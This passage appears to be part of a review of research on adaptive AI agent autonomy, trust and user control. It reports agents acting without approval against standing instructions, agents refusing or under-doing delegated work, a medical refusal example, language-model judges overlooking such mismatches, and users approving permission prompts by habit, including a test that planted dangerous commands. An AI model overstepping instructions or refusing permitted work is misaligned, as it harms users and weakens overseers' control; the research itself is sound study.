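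### Language models as judges of trust

Developers increasingly test agents on simulated users and have language models score the results, so it matters whether those scores reflect what these participants noticed. In the same paper, Oh and colleagues introduce Proactivity-Gym, which has ten simulated scenarios that each last seven to ten days. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. The researchers ran nine models in up to three software frameworks each, for 23 combinations. They measured how often each agent went as far as its user wanted, and separately had two language models rate how much the user would trust it.

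The best agent, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference on 52.4% of tasks, yet the judges gave it 4.25 out of 5 for trust. Across all runs, the judges' trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the agent's work, which corresponds to about half of the variation in the ratings. They correlated at only 0.23 with whether the agent had gone as far as the user wanted, which corresponds to about 5%.

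Oh and colleagues conclude that language-model judges largely overlook mismatches that people penalize. That is plausible, but the judges and the people rated different material. The judges scored runs by agents that ranged from barely functional to very good, so the quality of the work could strongly influence their ratings. The people read four logs in which the work was always correct, so almost nothing but the agent's conduct could affect their trust. Nobody had the judges rate those four logs. Until someone does, developers should not treat a high trust score from a language model as evidence that users will accept a change in autonomy.

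The simulation also showed that current agents mostly err by doing too little. When the user had fully delegated a task, agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. The human participants forgave this mistake more readily than doing too much.

### A house that overrules its owner

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023), volunteers carried out small tasks in a simulated smart home, such as turning on a lamp. In some versions the house worked against them, for instance by switching the light off to save energy after they had turned it on.

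The house had four levels of automation. At level 0 it only obeyed commands, at level 1 it offered information and suggestions, at level 2 it proposed actions and waited for a yes or no, and at level 3 it acted without asking or explicitly telling the user. The researchers also varied how often the house intervened, and whether it clashed with the user repeatedly or hardly at all. They removed rushed, inconsistent or otherwise suspect responses, which left 128 of 324, or about eight people for each of the 16 combinations.

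Trust averaged 5.70 when there was a lot of conflict and 6.30 when there was little (F(1,112) = 4.28, p = 0.04). The effect of conflict depended on the level of automation (F(3,112) = 7.19, p < 0.001). With little conflict, people trusted the house that acted alone about as much as the house that only followed commands (p = 0.18), but with a lot of conflict they trusted it significantly less (p = 0.03). How often the house intervened had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.19). Participants had read in advance that the house might not carry out some of their commands, so a general warning was not enough to prevent the loss of trust.

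Halvachi and colleagues recommend that a smart home lower its level of automation when conflict is likely, but their results only partly support this. Trust in the house that asked for confirmation did not differ significantly from trust in the house that acted alone, whether there was little conflict (p = 0.78) or a lot (p = 0.53). Trust was lowest, averaging 5.12, in the level 1 house, which only made suggestions. Reducing autonomy does not restore trust by itself, and a system that only makes suggestions can be trusted less than one that acts. Each participant saw a single, fixed level, so the experiment shows how trust responds when automation contradicts a command, but not how it responds when the level changes.

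### Changes that follow the work

Some changes in autonomy are easy to anticipate. For *Adapt and Overcome* (2023), Hauptman and colleagues asked 103 people to respond to ten short scenarios about an AI teammate on an incident response team, then interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team can set the AI's autonomy for each phase of the team's work, based on how formal the procedures and how predictable the tasks are. They also considered it vital that the AI adapt dynamically, in a human-like way.

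Those two recommendations conflict slightly. Everyone on the team can see when a phase of work begins, so they can predict a change that comes with it. The accountant knows when month-end starts, and if her agent always asks more questions in the last three days of the month, she will soon expect them. Dynamic adaptation to each person is harder to foresee. The evidence is about what people say they would want from a teammate they have only read about, so it doesn't show that adapting by phase keeps trust higher.

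In 2024 the same group followed this up with twelve contextual inquiries, questioning professionals in two kinds of team about their work while they did it. The researchers worried that people become less able to respond to an AI's failures as it does more by itself. They proposed that the AI's level of autonomy should take account of how its human teammates perceive it.

### Adaptation that people accepted

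Systems can also adapt without warning and not lose users' trust. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) compared three chatbots that answered questions about reimbursement for business travel. One always asked follow-up questions from a fixed tree, one always answered immediately, and the third used the wording of each message to decide whether to ask more or answer. Sixty-three people each had three conversations with one of the chatbots.

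The adaptive chatbot succeeded in 77% of conversations, compared with 57% for the one that answered at once and 44% for the one that asked everything. On questions whose answers depended on personal details, the success rates were 58%, 25% and 23%, respectively. Users also gave the adaptive chatbot a higher average trust rating, 3.16 out of 5 against 2.83 and 2.61, though the differences in trust were not significant.

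Vanderlyn and colleagues asked participants beforehand what they expected from a chatbot, and the answers conflicted. Some expected to type keywords and others to write as they would to a person, and some expected one answer and others a long exchange. Among people who then used the adaptive chatbot, expectations changed significantly in only two of eight respects, both for the better. They were less inclined to think they had to ask very specific questions, and more inclined to expect personalised answers. Vanderlyn and colleagues contrast this with 2019 work by Gagan Bansal and others, which found that adaptation can damage cooperation between people and AI when it does not fit what the people expect. The chatbot in Vanderlyn's study adapted towards each user's expectations, so it gave people less reason to be surprised.

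A robot that takes more initiative can even gain trust. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 29 people solve a detective puzzle with a small social robot that ran without a hidden human operator. For some, the robot only answered questions and signalled that it was available. For others, it also offered guidance and encouragement when it inferred that the person was stuck or frustrated. Among the 24 people whose conversations worked well enough to analyse, those whose robot also offered help rated their trust at 67 out of 100 on one scale and 77 on another, compared with 39 and 59 for the other group. The two groups did about equally well on the puzzles (66% and 60% accuracy, p = 0.47).

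Heron and Lau call this a pilot study. Their main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of the exchanges. When they included those sessions, the estimated advantage of the responsive robot shrank from around 15 and 13 points to about 7 on each scale, and the uncertainty around both estimates included zero. Assignment was not fully random, because people who replaced no-shows took the next free slot. The responsive robot also differed in more than its initiative. It encouraged people in 36% of exchanges and often said "we" and "let's", and its sessions tended to be longer. Its friendliness may have contributed more to the result than its initiative did.

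### What separates the cases

The experiments differ in whether the user had already said what she wanted and whether she could intervene before the system's choice took effect.

| Study | What the system did | What the user had said beforehand | Could she prevent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Acted without approval, or asked when told not to | A standing instruction | Not the unapproved actions; the agent reported them afterwards | Trust fell by 1.86 points out of 5 |
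| Halvachi and colleagues | Worked against her commands | A direct command | Not at the highest level | Trust was lower with more conflict |
| Gajos and colleagues | Changed the contents of an extra toolbar | Nothing | She could ignore it | Less sense of control, but no less use |
| Vanderlyn and colleagues | Asked more or fewer questions | Nothing | She saw each question as it came | No significant difference in trust |
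| Heron and Lau | Offered help and encouragement | Nothing | She could ignore it | Trust was higher |

High stakes can't be the main reason trust falls. Participants rated the agent much lower after the unauthorised calendar entry, even though the entry lasted only fifteen minutes, was correct and was easy to delete. Stakes do affect how much harm a surprise causes, as the cockpit accidents show.

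In the harmless adaptations, the user saw the change while she could still ignore it or respond to it. A chatbot that asks an unnecessary question, for example, has not yet taken any other action. Whether the user could see the change afterward doesn't explain the pattern, because the calendar agent reported its action immediately and in full.

The remaining possible explanation is that trust falls when a system goes against something the user has said, as it did in both studies where trust clearly fell. An agent that adapts only where the user has expressed no wish might therefore be able to change a good deal without losing much trust. But these experiments can't separate the effect of breaking an instruction from the effect of the user being unable to prevent the action, because most of the systems that broke an instruction were also ones the user couldn't stop.

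The accountant's situation falls between the two groups. She never told the agent to ask about every rule, but she got used to it and built her week around it. The pilots had given no standing instruction about modes either, yet they were surprised when the aircraft did something other than what they expected. Whether breaking a habit lowers trust as much as breaking a promise is an open question. Oh and colleagues' method could be used to test it, with the same four logs but no standing instruction, and an agent that asks for a few days and then stops.

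### When trust ought to fall

A fall in trust is sometimes justified. An agent that ignores an instruction has shown that it can't be relied on to follow instructions, so the participants who trusted it less had good reason to.

It is even reasonable for trust to recover slowly. For example, with invented numbers, a user might be 90% sure that her agent is dependable and asks 99% of the time when it should, and think there is a 10% chance that it is careless and asks only half of the time. She then expects about a 94% chance that it will ask next time. If it fails to ask, Bayes' rule lowers that to 57%. If it asks the time after, the figure rises only to 63%, and the agent would have to ask six times in a row to regain her initial confidence. Her confidence falls faster than it recovers because a dependable agent hardly ever fails to ask, while a careless one still asks half of the time.

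The participants' ratings also fell steeply and then partly recovered. This doesn't prove that they reasoned this way, and people may well overreact to a single lapse. But designers who treat the drop as irrational, or who try to restore the ratings quickly, would be trying to make users believe something the evidence doesn't support.

An unexpected change in autonomy can also make users lose trust in things the system still does reliably. The calendar agent got every booking right, so its user had reason to doubt only whether it would ask her. If she goes back to doing all the booking herself, she loses the help of an agent that books accurately. A single rating of how much someone would trust an agent, such as Oh and colleagues' main trust question, can't distinguish doubt about an agent's competence from doubt about whether it will ask.

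The opposite error, too much trust, is easier to miss because trust does not drop. Until the crew notices that the autoflight system has changed mode, they trust it as much as before, which is too much. The accountant's trust is also too high from the day the agent stops asking, but it falls only when she finds the wrong rule. If surveyed before then, she would say she was content. Heron and Lau's responsive robot raises a similar doubt, since people trusted it more without doing significantly better on the puzzles. Some of that trust may have been deserved, because the researchers who coded the transcripts judged that 84% of its turns contained helpful guidance, compared with 68% for the other robot. The rest may have come from its manner.

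A well-calibrated response from the accountant would be quite narrow. She should stop assuming the rules are unchanged when the agent says nothing, and read the changes herself at month-end, but she has no new reason to doubt its Python code.

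## How unrequested help affects the user's sense of competence and control

When the accountant finds that her agent changed a matching rule without asking, she may wonder why. Perhaps it had already learned what she wanted. Or perhaps it had concluded that her answer wouldn't be worth the interruption, in which case the change also reflects a judgment about her competence.

How much a user can infer about her rating from unrequested help depends on how selectively the agent gives it. If an agent writes every user's matching rules, the accountant learns nothing about how it rates her when it writes hers. Suppose instead that it takes over the rules for 80% of the users it rates as weak and 20% of those it rates as able, and that she initially thinks she is equally likely to be in either group. Once it takes over her rules, the chance that it rated her weak is 80%. The more closely a compensating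 rule follows the competence estimate, the more an increase in autonomy reveals that estimate. Under a restricting rule, an extra check-in suggests a low rating. A user who doesn't know which rule her agent follows could take offence at either more autonomy or an extra check-in.

### Unrequested help between people

Psychologists studied the effects of unrequested help among colleagues long before software could offer it. They distinguish reactive help, which the recipient asks for, from anticipatory help, which is unrequested. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) use two theories to explain why people find anticipatory help harder to accept.

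Self-affirmation theory holds that people want to see themselves as good and capable, and react defensively to events that challenge this view. At work, much of a person's self-image rests on doing the job well and without assistance, so a colleague's unrequested help can seem to imply that they have failed to do either. This causes self-threat, the feeling that an event casts doubt on one's competence or independence. According to social exchange theory, someone who asks for help accepts that she will owe something in return. She has not agreed to this when the help is unrequested, and may think less of the helper for it.

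Harari, Parke and Marr (2022) found that anticipatory help raised self-threat and made people less willing to accept it, especially when the helper had higher status. A recipient can value improvements to her spreadsheet and still dislike what accepting them seems to imply about her.

### An imagined presentation

Harari and Amir tested whether the same holds for machines. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined being consultants preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked for help with ideas, while others read that a message had popped up saying "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "Makes me question my competence" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and said how willing they would be to accept the help.

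The second experiment, with 571 workers, used an invented PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI to test two kinds of anticipatory help. The offering version displayed a message proposing to work on ideas and asking whether to proceed. The providing version displayed the message "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and attached a draft.

| Experiment | Helper | How the help came about | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept (1 to 7) |
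|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taylor | On request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| 1 | Taylor | Unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| 1 | ChatGPT | On request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| 1 | ChatGPT | Unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| 2 | PPointAI | On request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| 2 | PPointAI | Unrequested, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| 2 | PPointAI | Unrequested, provided | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help in both experiments, but every average was below 4, the neutral point. The typical participant disagreed that the help threatened her, though less firmly when she hadn't asked for it. The increase was a third of a point with ChatGPT (p = 0.015) and a full point with Taylor.

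The gap was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because people found it more threatening than Taylor even when they had asked for its help. Harari and Amir suggest that people can return a colleague's favour but have no such relationship with software. Their scale may also have contributed, because one of its five statements concerns losing status for having used the helper's ideas. Someone who worries about how it looks to use ChatGPT at all would agree with that statement whether or not they had asked for help.

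The scenarios themselves probably caused part of the difference in willingness, because participants who imagined typing a request for help had already decided, in the scenario, that they wanted it.

### What asking first can and cannot do

In the second experiment, users found an offer of help that waited for a yes no less threatening than a draft that arrived unannounced. The offer scored 0.09 points higher on threat, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.518). This result does not support designers' common assumption that a system can avoid giving offence by asking before it acts.

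Offering help and providing it did not differ significantly in self-threat, which limits how large the benefit of asking first could be. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 points in favour of offering to 0.36 points in favour of providing. Providing help raised self-threat by 0.37 points compared with waiting for a request, so at the end of the interval most favourable to offering, asking first would remove about half of that increase.

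The two versions also differed in what they required of the user. To accept the offer, she had to upload data and wait, while the draft was already finished and she could delete it. Asking first might well have looked better if PPointAI had overwritten her slides. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues strongly preferred an agent that sought approval when its user required it, because the alternative was an action she had forbidden. Asking first protects the user's authority over what happens, but it still suggests that she needs help, and she has already read that suggestion by the time she can decline.

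This matters less for the check-ins the accountant's agent should make. Harari and Amir studied a helper that volunteers to do part of the user's job, but when the agent asks whether one payment may settle several invoices, it is asking her for something it lacks. Nobody in these experiments received a question like that, so the experiments don't show that it would be threatening.

Because the scenarios were imagined, no participant had a real deadline or found out whether the draft was any good. Each read only one message, so the experiments can't show whether the threat fades after a month of useful suggestions or builds up. Harari and Amir measured intentions rather than use. They chose a presentation because other people judge it, which may have made the threat larger than it would be for private or routine work.

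### Who feels threatened

*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) used a scenario much closer to adaptive autonomy. Its 92 participants imagined writing code for a new feature and taking longer than usual. Either they asked an assistant called CoCreator to take over, or it contacted them to say it had noticed "you are taking more time than usual to write this code". In both versions, CoCreator would then share the finished code with the team, and the participant could not review it.

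When CoCreator acted first, participants reported a greater loss of confidence in their own abilities (4.21 against 3.45 out of 7) and expected to be less satisfied with it (3.14 against 4.23). Its remark amounts to telling users directly how competent it thinks they are, yet relative to how much people's answers varied, the effect on confidence was only slightly larger than the effect on self-threat in Harari and Amir's second experiment. The comparison is rough because there were so few participants.

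The loss of confidence depended on how much people knew about AI. In Diebel and colleagues' regression, CoCreator's initiative lowered confidence by about 1.8 points among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average, and did not lower it among people one standard deviation below. The questionnaire asked participants about their own knowledge, with items such as "I know pretty much about AI", although Harari and Amir attribute the difference to the knowledge that the AI displays. People who know more may take an AI's judgement of them more seriously, but the study did not test why.

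In an experiment with 199 software developers, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) found that uninvited help caused self-threat only when the agent was more competent than the developer (*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*). *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* reports an experiment with 135 participants in which unrequested help was more threatening when the task mattered to the participant's identity.

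These results suggest that the accountant faces little self-threat. Her agent writes better Python than she does, but Python isn't part of her professional identity. Matching payments to invoices is, and she has more expertise in it than the agent. If the agent rewrites her rules, she may be angry, but she has little reason to doubt her competence. A software developer working with a strong coding agent is more exposed, because the agent may outperform her at the work she takes pride in. A compensating rule makes this worse by giving the most unrequested help to the people the agent most clearly outperforms.

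### Expectations and terms

People also differ in how much initiative they expect from an assistant. Meurisch, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems*, collected 3,168 answers from 272 people, using software that tracked what they were doing in daily life and asked them questions at relevant moments. How far people expected an assistant to go depended on the situation and on their personality and demographic background. They also wanted initiative balanced with control and transparency. These were initial expectations, which using such an assistant might change.

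*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) likewise notes that expectations vary widely between fields and users. It also warns that researchers have validated the standard usability questionnaires only on systems that wait for commands. A system may therefore score well even if it helps at a bad moment or with something the user wanted to do herself.

One experiment with a working system gives a more favourable picture of help that users don't request in the moment. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had 66 people solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red one out. Each puzzle started with a three-dollar budget that shrank by a cent every second and by another five cents for each move the AI made. In one mode, participants pressed a button when they wanted help. In the other, they decided before the puzzle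 how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make.

The two modes led to about equal performance, but people who used the timer thought better of the AI, even when they finished with little money left. The AI took over the board when they stopped moving, which an onlooker might take as a sign that they were stuck. But the participants had set that rule themselves, so the intervention didn't reflect the AI's assessment of their ability. Solving a puzzle is also unlikely to be part of anyone's identity. This kind of help is closer to a standing request than to PPointAI's uninvited actions, and the result suggests that people object less to help that starts by itself than to help whose terms someone else has set.

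Users' control after handing over a task also seems to matter. In a study in Diebel's thesis, *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI's offer to take over a task raised self-threat and made people less willing to accept, but a strong sense of control after delegating could reduce both effects. CoCreator's scenario removed that control by ruling out any review of the code.

### Control as a separate good

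Self-threat explains only part of why people dislike unrequested help. Diebel and colleagues found that people's intention to use CoCreator fell by 1.64 points when it took the initiative, and by 1.41 points after accounting for their loss of confidence. The loss of confidence was therefore associated with only about a seventh of the drop. A similar calculation for Harari and Amir's second experiment attributes roughly half of the fall in willingness to self-threat. Both figures rest on correlations between answers that people gave in the same sitting. Even so, much of the objection seems to have another source. Loss of control is a likely one, since people who are sure of their ability may still want to do a task themselves.

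Competence and control are easier to separate in robotics, because a person who cannot lift her arm already knows that she needs the robot. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani and colleagues compared four ways of operating a robot arm: direct control, blending the user's commands with the robot's, their own method of assisting before the robot is certain of the user's goal, and full autonomy. Each step towards autonomy reduced how much people had to move the joystick, often without changing how long the task took. Each step also made people feel less in control, and this difference was significant between every pair of methods.

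In one sense those ratings were correct, since people with more help did have less control. Whether they minded is a separate question. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), which presented the first version of the method, surveyed users separately on whether they felt in control and whether they would like to use the system. A designer who measures only effort and speed will record each increase in autonomy as an improvement, even if users feel less in control.

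*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 24 wheelchair users, nearly all with limited or no use of their arms and hands, at a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf. Participants guided a robot arm to take an object from a shelf and put it in a basket. The system worked out which movements were most likely to be useful at each moment and showed them as arrows on smart glasses, and the user steered the arm along them. All of them completed the task. Afterwards, they rated how much automation they would like, from 0 for none to 10 for a robot that works entirely by itself.

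The most common answer was 5. The other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest. Participants agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential for them, but they did not want to depend on a device for everything. Robots like this appeal to many disabled people because they reduce dependence on carers, but a robot that left them nothing to do would make them dependent on the robot instead.

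The participants used the system for about an hour at a noisy fair. The system was itself halfway between manual and automatic, and people who are new to a technology often pick the middle of a scale. Fourteen of the participants had never used an assistive arm, and months of daily use could move their answers in either direction. Still, the result agrees with the earlier research on wheelchair users, and Kalinowska and colleagues add that people will give up control only for a significant gain in performance. Their example of too little control is a wheelchair with strict obstacle avoidance, which would treat moving close to a wall as an error and prevent it, even when the driver wants to let somebody pass.

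Rules that restrict delegation can also reduce a user's control. In *A Human-in-Control Model*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) describe a separate disruption, caused by deprivation, among workers who want to delegate more to AI than their employers allow. If the accountant's agent refuses to run a script until a colleague has reviewed it, she still makes every decision about the rules but can't choose whether to hand over the work.

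### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism is usually understood as interfering with someone's choice for her own good and without her consent. The charge against adaptive autonomy is that a system interferes in this way, by taking over or restricting a choice, because it judges the user unable to choose well. Any of these conditions may not hold, and the charge can apply quite differently to different actions by the same system.

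An agent that writes Python for an accountant takes no choice away from her, but one that decides how long a transfer may take to clear does. It is less clear whether an agent that refuses a job takes a choice away. She is still free to do the job another way, but that helps her little if her firm allows only one agent and the books close that night.

The motives for adjusting to a user are often mixed. An agent may check in less because interruptions annoy people, and a company may restrict novices because it fears being sued. Neither is paternalism, though a user might reasonably object to the second. The refusal to give a patient a tapering schedule in Gringras's *IatroBench* is closer to paternalism, because the patient's own body was at stake and the refusal seems to have depended on who the person asking said they were. Concern for her safety presumably contributed to the refusal, even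 if fear of liability did too.

An adaptive system differs from an ordinary safety rule because it judges the user's ability. A seat belt law is paternalistic, but it applies to every driver and so doesn't insult any one of them. An adaptive agent singles people out, and it can do so wrongly, for instance by taking hesitant English for a lack of skill. It could instead make a milder judgement, such as that an accountant has missed a fact, rather than that she can't be trusted with the decision. It should then tell her the fact.

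In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. A robot arm that is about to knock over a glass may likewise have no time to warn anyone, but a coding agent nearly always does. If it sees that an accountant's rule would clear the same payment twice, it can tell her and let her decide, so Mill's argument does not justify silently overruling her.

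Most systems are weakest on consent. A user who installs an agent has agreed to some automation, but hardly to an adjustment she doesn't know about, based on an estimate of her ability she has never seen. The people who set Luo's timer had consented much more fully, although the AI took over their board as completely as it would under any compensating rule.

The objection that unrequested help undermines a user's sense of competence and control is strongest when an agent quietly makes decisions that belong to the user, and weak when it does work she has handed over. Three replies are meant to weaken the objection further.

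A fixed level of autonomy isn't neutral, because every default reflects some judgement about users. Asking everyone to approve every edit, for example, assumes that they can read code, so it works badly for an accountant who can't. But a shared default is not a judgement of her in particular, and she can learn it or complain about it together with other users. The need for some default therefore doesn't justify changing it for one person without telling her.

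Novices may also welcome support, and there is some evidence that they do. The wheelchair users wanted a degree of automation, and people who knew little about AI lost no confidence when CoCreator stepped in. Ma and colleagues' novices tended to supervise less than they had said they usually did, which suggests they were glad to hand the work over. But a user who would welcome support will generally accept it if the agent asks, so this is a reason to offer help and gives little reason to help without asking. Wanting help with the work also doesn't imply wanting someone else to make the decisions.

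The most serious reply is that paternalism concerns a person's own good, while many errors harm other people. A wrong ledger entry, for example, can harm a firm's partners and suppliers. Where that risk is real, a system can have good grounds to limit what an unskilled user does with it, and the limit isn't paternalistic. Driving licences rest on the same reasoning, but they apply one published standard to everybody. The learner also knows when she is being tested, and if she fails, she can find out why and try again. A user has none of these protections when an agent privately estimates her competence from the way she phrases her requests, and the risk to others is no reason to deny them to her.

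## Letting the user set the autonomy, or setting it by risk

Much of the case against adaptive autonomy concerns a system that changes its own level using an estimate the user has never seen. The simplest remedy is to let the user set the level. The accountant's agent could have a control for how often it asks, and leave it where she sets it. Or the agent could propose a change and wait for her consent, for instance by saying it has seen enough of her matching rules to handle small changes alone. The proposal may still sting, as offers of help did in Harari and Amir's experiments, but she can refuse it.

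People seem to want an arrangement like this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. How much they wanted to automate varied widely between areas, and in their written comments they favoured letting AI do substantial parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. These preferences don't show whether people use that authority well.

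### Adaptive against adaptable automation

Human factors researchers have compared the two approaches mostly in simulated control tasks. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had people perform a tracking task and a resource management task while watching an automated system for failures. A computer could take over the tracking.

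In the first experiment, 40 students wore electrodes. For half of them, the computer took over the tracking task or handed it back according to an index of engagement calculated from their brain activity. Each of the others got the same switches as a partner in the first group, so their own brain activity had no effect on the switching. The two groups performed about equally well, but among students prone to complacency about automation, those using the adaptive system had better situation awareness.

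In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button to hand over the tracking for ten seconds, and the rest again received a partner's schedule. The button group managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than the people who got the same help without having to decide when. The main drawback of user control is that choosing when to delegate is itself a task and competes with the others. When Bailey and colleagues compared the brain-based group with the button group, the only significant difference was that the button group had a higher workload. They had also expected better performance with the adaptive system, but they didn't find it.

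The button probably makes user control look worse than it is, because anyone who wanted continuous help had to press it six times a minute, while the accountant might change her setting once a month. The comparison is also between two separate experiments.

The largest pooled estimate doesn't show whether the user or the system should change the level of automation. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found that automation whose level changed during use improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, reduced workload by about 0.50 and raised trust by about 0.40, compared with fixed automation or manual control. These results support changeable automation over fixed automation, but they include some studies in which the user did the switching. The figures are also approximate, and the paper gives no interval for trust.

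Johnson reports that systems that responded to the operator's state, such as overload, had the largest benefits, while those that responded to the operator's performance had the smallest and least consistent ones. Operators could feel corrected when the system took over after a small error. A competence estimate resembles a performance trigger, since it also changes the level of autonomy based on how well the user seems to be doing. In a 2012 experiment that Johnson discusses, people who controlled the automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident, while those with performance-triggered automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Bailey and colleagues found the opposite for workload, and the different triggers may explain why.

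No approach clearly performs best. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Thordarson Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 articles and concluded only that adaptive automation could improve performance, depending on the context and the design. Letting users choose doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Operators in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) could choose how much information an automated system gave them about itself, but they used its advice no more accurately than when the amount was fixed. The level of automation a person picks also depends on more than skill at the task. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) studied how it varies with the ability to control attention.

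### Delegating as a supervisor does

A single autonomy setting forces the accountant to choose one level for both the work she understands and the work she doesn't. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed a delegation interface, which works more like a manager instructing staff. The person and the machine share a model of the task that breaks a job into parts and the parts into steps. The user can hand over a whole job or specify how to do one part of it.

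Miller and Parasuraman compared their approach to a sports team's playbook. Each play's name stands for a plan the whole team knows, so the captain can call it in a word and add a variation. They built a prototype for planning missions with unmanned aircraft and argued that the approach keeps the supervisor's workload manageable.

The accountant's playbook might contain a play called "month-end", which imports the statements, matches payments to invoices and lists whatever it couldn't match. In an ordinary month she would only have to call it. In a month with many part-payments, she could open the matching step and forbid any match that covers more than three invoices. She would never have to make decisions about Python code, because none of the steps she can open contain any.

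This removes much of the work of managing autonomy, but somebody has to write the plays and decide which steps the user can open. The user also has to notice when a familiar play no longer fits, such as when the bank changes what its statements contain.

### What users do when they hold the setting

The best data on people who set an agent's autonomy themselves come from coding. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

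Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more intervention, and part of the rise in automatic approval may be people discovering the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

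Supervising this way takes skill. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The accountant could do that for a matching rule but not for the code. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, and that the change may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The users who kept the approval prompts were not necessarily supervising more closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, and most of them probably are. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do push back when a question gives them something to think about.

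A controlled study gives much stronger evidence that people approve prompts out of habit. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent on coding tasks, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

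Even with that allowance, the decline within sessions is a problem for any agent that estimates competence. The check-in example treated a user's chance of catching an error as a property of the user, but here it also depended on how often the agent had already asked. An agent that checks in about every command to be safe may turn a moderately good reviewer into a poor one and then record her as poor.

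*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect working at a higher level of autonomy than its configuration shows. The paper proposes checking the reviewer as well as the agent, by tracking how long she takes to approve, how often she edits or rejects, and whether she notices proposals that contain a deliberate error, which the system blocks before they can do harm.

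Planted errors would also help an agent learn about a user from her reviews, because a good agent makes few real mistakes for her to catch. Suppose the agent thinks a user is equally likely to be someone who catches 90% of errors or someone who catches 20%. If she catches three planted errors in a row, the odds that she catches 90% rise from even to about 91 to 1. She should know that the agent runs such tests.

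### Judging the action

A system can set its autonomy by how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it, without estimating the user's ability. The check-in formula shows when this is enough. For the agent and check-in in that example, asking is worthwhile if the user's chance of catching an error exceeds 2 / (1 + L), where L is the loss from an uncaught error. If L is 1, the threshold is 1, so even a perfect reviewer isn't worth interrupting. If L is 20, the threshold is below 0.1, so nearly any reviewer is worth interrupting. The decision to ask depends on the user's ability only at intermediate stakes, but at high stakes her ability still matters for whether the job should go ahead.

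Like any shared default, a rule about actions also doesn't single the user out, and she can learn it. It won't change because she did badly one afternoon.

Many developers already set autonomy by risk. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, written specifications that let a coding agent work through repeated steps without a prompt for each. Of these loops, 36% include human approval, concentrated on actions that are destructive, financial, external or in live systems. The loops are published designs, so they show what people intend rather than how the approvals work in practice.

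However, the same action can harm some users more than others. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that knows a customer dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair that suits her. Whether it should buy them without asking depends on how good its evidence about the shoes is, whether she can return them, how the price compares with what she normally spends, and whether the sale is really about to end. A good guess about her taste does not answer these questions. Three of them concern the product or the shop, but the agent can judge the price only against her usual spending.

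### Asking only when there is a risk

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that sets autonomy based on the action with 450 people. Each participant supplied real personal information, including some they did not want others in the scenario to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion of travel plans.

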